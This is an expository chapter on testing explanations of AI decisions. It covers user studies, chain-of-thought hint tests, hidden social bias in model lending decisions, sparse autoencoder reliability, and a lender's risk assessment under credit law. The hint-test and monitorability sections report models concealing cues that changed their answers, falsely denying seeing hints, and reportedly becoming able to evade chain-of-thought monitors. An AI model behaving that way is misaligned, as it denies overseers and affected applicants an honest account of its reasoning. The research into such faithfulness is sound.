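Results like these are hard to combine because researchers measure different things. At the Dagstuhl seminar, one speaker had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications, and another noted that researchers rarely try to replicate studies. Stumpf and colleagues therefore propose designs that other researchers can adapt. They would first check that an explanation is faithful and stable, and only then test it on people, with measures that suit the task.

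In their most detailed example, a nurse has to choose which of ten patients should get the one free intensive care bed. She chooses once without help, then again after seeing an AI system's ranking of the patients by urgency. One group of nurses sees only the ranking, a second sees it with counterfactual explanations, and a third sees it with feature attributions. The system ranks the right patient first in 80% of cases. The researchers report the nurses' decisions separately for right and wrong rankings, because an overall average would not show whether the nurses rely too much on the system.

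Asking people for a decision before they see the advice also shows who changed their mind. If a nurse chose the right patient and then switched to the AI's wrong choice, the advice did harm, but a nurse who had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice may have ignored it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also reveals the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, so researchers can tell which of them changed the decision.

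For developers who want to improve a model, Stumpf and colleagues suggest giving experts about 20 medical images, three of which the model has misclassified. Only some experts see explanations, but all correct the model's labels. The researchers then retrain the model on the corrections and measure its accuracy. Comparing the model only before and after the corrections would not show whether the explanations helped, because experts might have corrected it just as well without them.

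The proposals for auditing are less convincing. Stumpf and colleagues sensibly ask whether the auditor understands the system and whether the explanations are faithful and stable and cover enough cases. But they also count the auditor's trust in the system among the most important measures, although an auditor who uncovers discrimination ought to trust it less. In their hiring example, they also measure how fair people think the system is, but earlier experiments on perceived fairness showed that this doesn't test whether people can spot an unfair system. Giving some auditors a biased version of the system and others an unbiased one would test this ability directly.

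The same idea would work for applicants who want to contest a decision. Researchers could give volunteers fictitious loan files and refusal letters, plant an error in half of the files, and ask each volunteer whether to object and on what grounds. They would need to count unfounded objections as well as justified ones, because if a letter led everyone to object, volunteers would challenge every faulty file even if the letter hadn't helped them recognise the errors.

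Any of these tests needs enough cases in which the model is wrong. If 30 nurses in each group make ten decisions and the model is wrong in 20% of them, only 60 decisions per group can reveal over-reliance. If the nurses who see only the ranking follow half of the wrong rankings, the difference in over-reliance between two groups has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A study of this size could easily miss the effect of an explanation that cut over-reliance from 50% to 40%.

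## Explanations of language models

A lender that asks a language model to assess a loan application can also ask it to give its reasons in ordinary English. Many current models also write a long passage of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers who do not want to rely on what a model writes can instead look inside the network and try to describe what it represents at each point. Both the model's written explanations and the researchers' descriptions are easier to read than a list of SHAP scores, but being easier to read is not evidence that they accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

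### The hint test

A sensible chain of thought may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. To check, a tester plants an influence that she knows about. She asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B. She then asks it again with a cue, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention the professor. The result is a rate:

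faithfulness rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue / all switches to the cued answer

In 2023, Turpin and others introduced a test of whether a model's stated reasoning mentions the cues that influence its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added cues to hard reasoning questions, such as attributing an answer to an authority or giving worked examples in which the position of the answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their reasoning never mentioned it. Turpin and others also found that models gave answers in line with social stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotypes.

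In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, which are trained to produce long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although its answer followed the hint.

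### Rates in 2026

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Each cue pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched answers 10,276 times in response to the five cues that added text. A language model judged that the reasoning depended on the cue in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Young also tried a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to three other judges.

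| Cue | Switches | Rate, single judge | Rate, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

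The two rates for the professor differ by 43 points, probably because a model can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. The first method tests whether the argument depends on the professor's opinion, while a keyword match requires only a mention. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Comparing rates from different studies therefore does not show whether models have become more faithful.

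The lowest rate, 35.5%, may be an underestimate. The claim about an earlier answer changed only 11% of answers, and any added sentence might change a close decision. If 2% of answers had switched to the cued option for reasons unrelated to the cue, they would account for about 120 of the 650 switches. Excluding them would raise the rate to about 44%, assuming that none of them mentioned the cue.

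A faithful chain of thought also doesn't help someone who sees only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model switched its answer to follow a cue. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the cue in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it acknowledged the cue in neither. An applicant who received only the answer would not see the reason for it in about two thirds of such cases.

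Models may acknowledge hints less often when the hints point to the right answer. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a related decline in monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting significantly lower monitorability across most output lengths. These results are not hint-test rates, and OpenAI's conclusion that Astra-class models could evade monitors rests largely on tests that instructed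 the model to do so.

### Whether leaving out the hint is unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network's answer, so it may omit the hint and still describe other influences correctly.

They first ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the switches as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the reasoning from those cases. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains, and in one setting it changed for 60%. Another test made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one model, at least half of the chains this test could assess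 contained a step that affected the answer.

Reasoning can pass these tests and still leave out a cause of the decision. Suppose an applicant's religion leads a lender's model to write that her debt is too high, and the model then refuses her because of that text. Deleting the text might change the decision, so the reasoning would pass, but the applicant would not learn that her religion played a part. In their own causal analysis, Zaman and Srivastava found that a cue can affect a model's answer partly through reasoning that does not mention it.

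They also generated many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the cue. With 16 chains, this chance was close to 90% for one model and the professor cue, but below 50% for the other two models. For cues in metadata or black squares next to the answer, more chains hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor as evidence of incompleteness. But if each chain independently mentions the professor 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

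1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%.

A user normally gets one chain, and 87% of chains would omit the professor. The experiment is better evidence of explanation multiplicity, since the same model can give different explanations for the same question.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of the reasoning false. But an omission alone can harm an applicant who wants to contest a decision, as when the bank in the earlier example left out the counterfactual about gender.

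### Social bias that the reasons leave out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such omissions in hiring, lending and university admissions. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and suggested attributes that might affect decisions, such as religion or fluency in Spanish. The researchers generated two versions of each application, one that emphasised the attribute and one that removed or reduced it, and submitted both to seven models. They reported a hidden bias if the attribute significantly changed the approval rate and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the two decisions differed. Even a statement that religion was "not a factor" counted as citing it.

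Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application indicated a minority religion. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it reasoned that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem in one version but was outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who saw only that one. In hiring, the hidden biases involving gender or race favoured women and Black applicants by about three to five points.

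Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its loan decisions differed between versions of an application, but it may have done so more often when religion mattered. The reported significance level implies that the decisions differed for roughly 350 of the 2,500 applications, about 220 times in favour of the minority religion and 130 times against it. Claude assessed each version only once, so some differences were probably due to chance. If chance explains all 130 differences against the minority religion and an equal number in its favour, religion decided only about 90 cases. Claude cited religion in about 44 cases, so it could have done so in up to half of those where it mattered. The evidence of bias is still strong, but the evidence that Claude's reasoning conceals it is weaker than the 12.4% figure suggests.

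*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. An auditor who searched only the reasoning for bias would therefore miss some biased decisions. Submitting paired applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, is a better test because it doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning.

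### Descriptions of internal features

When a language model processes a text, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, each list contains 2,304 numbers. A single number seldom has one clear meaning, possibly because the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list and has to use combinations of numbers to represent them.

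A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these concepts. It rebuilds each list x from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here each d is a feature's direction, which is itself a list of 2,304 numbers, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the z values are zero. The usual training method minimises

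‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all z values),

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second penalises using many features. A common variant called TopK instead keeps only the k most active features.

A dictionary for Gemma can contain 73,728 features, too many for people to label by hand. Another language model therefore writes a description of each feature, such as "adverbs that express frequency", based on passages where the feature is active. To score the description, a model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other passages.

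### Readable features in untrained networks

A high automated interpretability score does not show that the network learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the randomisation test for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting networks. In many settings, the feature descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap was wider for the smaller models.

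Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. This suggests the score mainly detects a consistent link between words and network activity. A random network also responds consistently to the word "lion", so an SAE can find a readable lion feature in it. In trained networks, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few.

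In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) random. Their constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the constrained SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. In the mildest version, each direction only had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The close scores show that these measures are a poor way to tell learned features from largely random ones. They do not show that learning was useless, because a direction at 0.8 can still contain a substantial learned component.

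Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. A developer who judged these SAEs by how well they reproduced the data would have rated them equally good.

### Two training runs, two dictionaries

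Paulo and Belrose (2026; results first appeared in 2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that SAEs trained with different random seeds often produce different dictionaries. If SAEs discovered the features that a network really uses, the dictionaries should be the same. They paired the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for what activated the features and for their directions. Only 30% of features were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a smaller dictionary for Pythia 160M.

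Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one run. Some of these had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. An auditor who finds no feature about race in one dictionary therefore cannot conclude that the network doesn't represent race.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that suitable design choices can make SAEs much more consistent. Their TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.80 between runs on a real language model. This does not directly contradict the 30%, because the average would also be 0.80 if 70% of features matched at 0.98 and the rest at 0.38. On artificial data, TopK scored 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE, but the researchers had given it the correct number of features and the correct k, which nobody knows for a real network. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less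 stable than the standard design on real networks.

The stability of a sparse autoencoder's features depends heavily on its settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. It also shows that statistics from a single run can predict which features are stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time.

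In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to find out what the unstable features are. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them harmed the network's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

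Unstable features need not be noise, because the same part of a network can have several equally good descriptions. Suppose one run finds three features pointing along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), which are also at right angles to each other. Both sets span the same space, but no feature in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none would count as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features in GPT-2 changed between runs, but the space they spanned was largely reproducible.

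Dictionaries built from the features that recurred most often across runs were more stable and rebuilt the network's activity almost as well as ordinary SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves stability within a single run by tying the weights that detect each feature to the weights that represent it.

Neither improvement proves that the recurring features are the ones the network uses. An SAE whose directions were fixed at the same random values in every run would be perfectly stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends reporting stability together with the effects of removing or activating features, and treating any dictionary as one valid description among several. Removal tests can give misleading results when features are redundant, as they can with redundant words.

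### Old faults and a new one

Instability is harder to fix in written explanations than in attributions. A lender can average SHAP scores over many runs, but it cannot average two chains of thought when one cites debt as the reason for a rejection and the other cites income. If the lender showed the applicant both, she would not know which to act on.

Tests that use hints or artificial features have the same limits as tests of saliency maps that use planted patches. For example, a professor's opinion is easy to mention, so a model that acknowledges a hint about it might still omit the influence of an applicant's name.

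Fluent text can add to the risk of over-reliance. A loan officer may investigate if a SHAP list puts an odd feature first, but a well-written paragraph about excessive debt gives her little reason to. The model being explained also writes the explanation, so training can change the explanation without changing the reasons for the decision. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers might train models to mention hints instead of making their reasoning more faithful.

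A natural language autoencoder describes a network's internal state in words, then tries to rebuild the state from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the description is scored on how well the state can be rebuilt, just as developers once judged chains of thought by whether they led to better answers. A description could therefore score highly because it distinguishes one state from another, without explaining why that state led the model to, for example, refuse a loan.

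## Carrying out a risk assessment of an explanation system

The lender's explanation system includes the explanation method, the model, the background records, the wording of the letters and the staff who answer applicants' questions. A risk assessment involves listing the ways this system could harm people, testing for each one, and deciding in advance who will act on a bad result.

### The 2025 framework and its list of risks

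Nannini and Huyskes designed their framework for organisations that have to do this work. They found the risks by thematic analysis, sorting recurring concerns in a body of literature into themes. The framework has several layers, each with strategies for intervention, management and documentation. The lender could intervene by replacing a faulty explainer, manage the risk by naming the person who decides to replace it, and document the reasons.

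Nannini (2024), in *Explainability in Process Mining*, gives a detailed list of risks under similar headings. The technical risks include manipulated explanations, worse explanations for some groups and unreliable tests. The contextual risks are easier to miss, because a lender could measure its explainer thoroughly and never come across them. The examples here are hypothetical:

| Group of contextual risks | How it might arise at the lender |
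|---|---|
| Security | An explanation mentions a rare combination of values that identifies another customer |
| Accountability | Nobody knows who chose the background records |
| Reception | A loan officer accepts an explanation because it confirms her first impression |
| Argument and logic | A letter says, "We refused you because your score was too low" |
| Under- and overdetermination | Several explanations fit the same refusal, or a letter lists more causes than the refusal needed |
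| Reification and essentialism | Staff treat "high-risk" as part of a person's nature instead of a category in a model |

Three researchers compiled the list by coding papers found partly by searching for words such as "vulnerabilities" and "adversarial attacks". The list therefore shows which faults researchers have written about, but not how common or harmful the faults are. A lender still has to decide which faults matter for its own letters.

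Nannini and Huyskes call their framework theoretical and discuss it through a conceptual case study. Such a study can show that the framework's parts fit together, but not whether using it helps an organisation find more faults.

Nannini's thesis proposes a step-by-step method for process mining, which reconstructs how an organisation works from time-stamped records. An organisation using the method first finds out what people need explained, then locates the decisions involved, chooses types of explanation, builds the tools and fits them into daily work. The thesis applies the method to a hypothetical hospital that treats heart valve disease, where clinicians might want to know why a patient's final treatment differed from the one first planned.

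The thesis also includes a self-assessment questionnaire in which an organisation picks its top three priorities from a list that includes accurate and reliable explanations, compliance, speed and scalability. An organisation could pick compliance, speed and scalability and leave out accuracy. A lender should not copy this design, because accurate explanations should be a condition for using the system at all.

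### Legal duties

American lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. The rule's official interpretation, as described in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The circular reason in the table, that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, is also insufficient under Regulation B.

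This amounts to a loose legal requirement of faithfulness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the interpretation doesn't prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons. For example, the lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or of only those at or slightly above the pass mark.

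The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, stated in 2022 that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy. The Bureau withdrew this guidance in 2025, but the law and the official interpretation still stand. In 2026 it removed Regulation B's "effects test", which had covered practices that disadvantage a group without openly treating it differently. The ban on treating people differently because of a protected attribute remains, so a lender whose model uses race directly still violates it, and an inaccurate notice could hide the violation.

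The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation, but a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

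The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and three of its articles bear on explanations:

| Article | Duty or right |
|---|---|
| 13 | Developers must give the organisations that use a system the information they need to interpret its output |
| 14 | Human overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and guard against relying on it too much |
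| 86 | People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements |

None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy for explanations or specifies how to test them. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for credit assessment, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so a lender should take advice on when it applies. The data protection duties already apply.

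### How a bank would choose its reasons

The American rules let lenders decide what makes one reason more important than another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega examine the Wells Fargo procedure, which Nair and others developed and the bank later sought to patent. The procedure reports the factors that account for the largest shares of the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile, as measured by Shapley values.

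Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is the same as choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of the faithfulness correlation, a test that compares features' scores with the effect of replacing those features. A bank that checked its notices with that version would always get the best possible result, so it would learn nothing from the check. The quality of the notices depends on whether the choices made in designing the procedure suit the notices' purpose.

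One of these choices is the reference profile. Nair and others illustrate the procedure with a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each input, though they also discuss alternatives. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, and should help the applicant see where she fell short. One of the two official examples also uses people at or just above the threshold.

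For example, suppose the lender uses the earlier risk score of 0.2 × debt + 3 × missed payments and refuses anyone who scores above 8. An applicant with debt of 45% of income and one missed payment scores 12, so the lender refuses them.

| Approved reference profile | Its score | Debt's share | Missed payments' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt 20%, no missed payments | 4 | **5** | 3 |
| Debt 40%, no missed payments | 8 | 1 | **3** |
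| Debt 25%, one missed payment | 8 | **4** | 0 |

Using the profile that scores 4 makes debt the main reason, partly because that profile is far better than the lender requires. The other two profiles are both exactly on the approval line, yet they lead to different main reasons. Choosing a reference near the line therefore rules out some profiles but does not determine the main reason.

Nair and others mention using the point on the line closest to the applicant. Someone must then decide how many percentage points of debt are equivalent to one missed payment. Averaging over everyone near the line avoids that decision, but the reason then depends on who those people are. Debt is the main reason if half of them resemble one of the two profiles and half resemble the other, but missed payments become the main reason if three quarters have debt of 40% and no missed payments.

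Deciding what to do is harder when factors have an effect only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
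|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit use figure alone would cut the applicant's odds of default by a factor of about 55, compared with 20 for late payments and 12 for inquiries. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

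Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem either. If the penalty applied when either factor was bad, and both were, changing only one would make no difference, so this ranking would credit neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting does not determine how to treat joint effects. Dividing a joint effect between the factors avoids counting it twice, but the notice is also meant to educate, which is a reason to favour the factors whose correction would help most. They leave the procedure's remaining choices, such as how to combine the results of many comparisons, to future work.

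Even without an answer, a bank could keep the Shapley ranking for the principal reasons, run its model on each possible correction to the file, and add the most effective correction to the letter.

### A worked assessment

Martens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) observe that what counts as a good explanation depends on the goals, the people involved and the context. The lender should therefore write down who will use its letters, and why, before it chooses tests.

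Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, using a model with five inputs: income, debt, job tenure, loan size and postcode. Each refusal letter names two main reasons and one change that would have led to approval. The lender finds the reasons by calculating Shapley values with independent filling. The background data describe the 400 people it approved by the narrowest margins last year. The thresholds in the table are illustrative and do not come from any law or standard.

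| Risk | User and purpose | Possible failure | Test | Illustrative threshold | Owner | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns | Applicant checks her file for errors | A second run gives different reasons | Recalculate the reasons in 500 letters five times | The same two reasons every time | Head of model development | Stop the letters until developers find the cause |
| Retraining | Applicant follows the advice and reapplies | The new model refuses her | Try past advice on ten candidate models | The chosen model honours 95% of it | Manager who approves new models | Choose another candidate, or honour the advice for a fixed period |
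| Group gaps | Compliance officer checks that the letters serve every group | Reasons are less accurate for one group | Compare the faithfulness results by group | Gap below 5 points, including the margin of error | Compliance officer | Find out which cases the explainer gets wrong and correct the method |
| Faithfulness | Applicant learns which factors mattered most | The letter leaves out a more important factor | Replace each pair of factors with values from narrowly approved applicants | In 90% of cases, no other pair lowers the risk more | Validation team outside model development | Choose the reasons by direct replacement |
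| User understanding | Applicant decides what to change or contest | She misreads the letter | Give volunteers fictitious files and letters, half with a planted error | In every group, 80% name the right change, 60% contest a faulty file and at most 10% contest a sound one | Head of customer communications | Rewrite the letters and test them again |

The threshold for reruns can be strict because five inputs have only 32 possible subsets. The lender can evaluate all of them against all 400 background records, which takes at most 12,800 model runs per applicant and involves no random sampling. Any difference between reruns would come from a programming error. A lender with 20 inputs could not evaluate every subset for most models and would have to tolerate some variation.

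The other thresholds are easier to judge as numbers of people. At 90% faithfulness, up to 1,000 letters a year would leave out a more important factor. If 2,000 applicants follow the lender's advice and the new model approves 95% of them, 100 will be refused again, perhaps after a year of paying off debt. Those 100 people might well be worse off than the 1,000, so the lender could reasonably require more than 95% or promise to honour all its advice.

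The faithfulness test is deliberately different from the method that chooses the reasons. Five factors form ten pairs, so a pair chosen at random would pass about 10% of the time. The notice in the example from Shanklin and colleagues would also fail the test, because replacing late payments and inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5, while replacing late payments and credit use lowers them by 7. Before sending each letter, the lender should also rerun the model with the letter's recommended change.

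Measuring the gap between two groups requires a large sample. If about 90% of letters in each group pass the faithfulness test, 100 letters per group give a margin of error of about 8 points on the gap, so even a measured gap of zero would miss the threshold. With 800 letters per group, the margin is about 3 points.

Suppose the validation team tests 800 letters to the majority and 200 to a minority, and 94% of the majority's letters pass but only 79% of the minority's. The overall rate is 91%, so the system meets its faithfulness threshold, but it fails the group test by a wide margin because of the 15-point gap. Most errors are in letters to applicants with both high debt and a short time in their job, because the model penalises that combination heavily and the Shapley calculation splits the penalty between the two factors. A larger share of the minority are in this position. The lender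 should choose reasons by direct replacement for everyone, since a separate method for one group would create a new difference in treatment. It should also repeat the other tests, because the new reasons might be harder to understand or less consistent from one model to the next.

If no explanation method passes, the lender could replace the model with one that people can interpret directly. If a language model writes the final letters, someone has to check that it states the calculated reasons correctly.

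The lender should record the claim each letter makes, the model version, the background data, every test result and the name of the person who approved the system's use. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers the explainer's settings, but a record of those settings would not show whether the letters worked. Naming the person who approved the system also helps with what Nannini calls the traceability of explanation design, the difficulty of finding out who is responsible for an explanation's assumptions. Even if the lender buys its explainer from another company, this person should work for the lender and be able to stop the letters.

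New models, changes to the letters or a run of similar complaints should each trigger a new assessment. A change in the background data should too, since the people near the approval threshold this year may differ from last year's.

### Single trust scores

Five results are harder to compare than one, and some researchers propose combining them. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, define a trust score as

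trust = 0.5 × robustness + 0.5 × fidelity.

Robustness is high if the explanation stays similar when the auditor adds a little noise to the input. To measure fidelity, the auditor replaces the highest-ranked features with their averages and calculates

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top features replaced)| / |f(x)|,

then averages the results for several numbers of features.

The score was tested on models that predict levels of malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. The dataset has only 253 records, and the audit covered 30 of them. Still, it showed that a very accurate model can have empty explanations. For some records, SHAP gave every feature a value of zero for an XGBoost model (a tree ensemble) that separated the classes almost perfectly.

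But the fidelity formula appears to be the wrong way round. The paper says that a value near 1 means that replacing the top features noticeably changes the prediction. In the formula, a value of 1 means that the prediction doesn't change at all. On the neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the output by an average of 1.6%, compared with 16.1% for SHAP's top three. By the paper's own description SHAP did better, yet LIME got the higher fidelity. Reversing the fidelity part changes which explainer wins:

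| Neural network | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.694 | **0.738** |
| Average fidelity, as published | 0.764 | **0.885** |
| Trust score, as published | 0.729 | **0.812** |
| Trust score with fidelity reversed | **0.465** | 0.427 |

A reader could not notice the problem from the 0.812 alone, but probably would if the 1.6% and 16.1% were reported separately.

The robustness part has a different fault. When SHAP returned only zeros, the researchers added a tiny number to every score so that they could calculate the result. An empty explanation then ranks all features equally. If the explanation is also empty after the auditor adds noise, the two match perfectly. These empty explanations would have raised the robustness score of XGBoost with SHAP, which was the highest in the study at 0.978.

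Averaging also lets a good result make up for a bad one. An explainer with a robustness of 1 and a true fidelity of 0.4 averages 0.7, the same as one that scores 0.7 on both, although it may be giving applicants the same wrong reasons every time. The score also doesn't measure gaps between groups or whether anyone understands the explanations.

Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses detail and that choosing the weights requires judgement. They argue that the score makes the trade-off between stability and fidelity explicit, but it does so only for readers who know the weights and both component scores. With fidelity reversed, giving robustness a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5 would put LIME ahead again, by 0.582 to 0.580.

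*ff4ERA* (2025), which calculates broader ethical risk scores for AI systems, similarly depends on judgement. It uses fuzzy logic, which allows for degrees between true and false. In its sensitivity analysis, the weights and certainty levels set by experts had the dominant influence on the result. The paper presents this as confirmation that the design works as intended. This influence also means that two panels of experts could give the same system quite different scores, and a board that saw only the scores would not know why.

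A single score can still help narrow dozens of candidate explainers to a few for proper testing. Before sending letters to applicants, the lender should require the system to pass every test in its assessment. If the board wants a one-line summary, the lender can report "four of five tests passed; reasons are less accurate for one group" and name the person responsible for fixing the problem.
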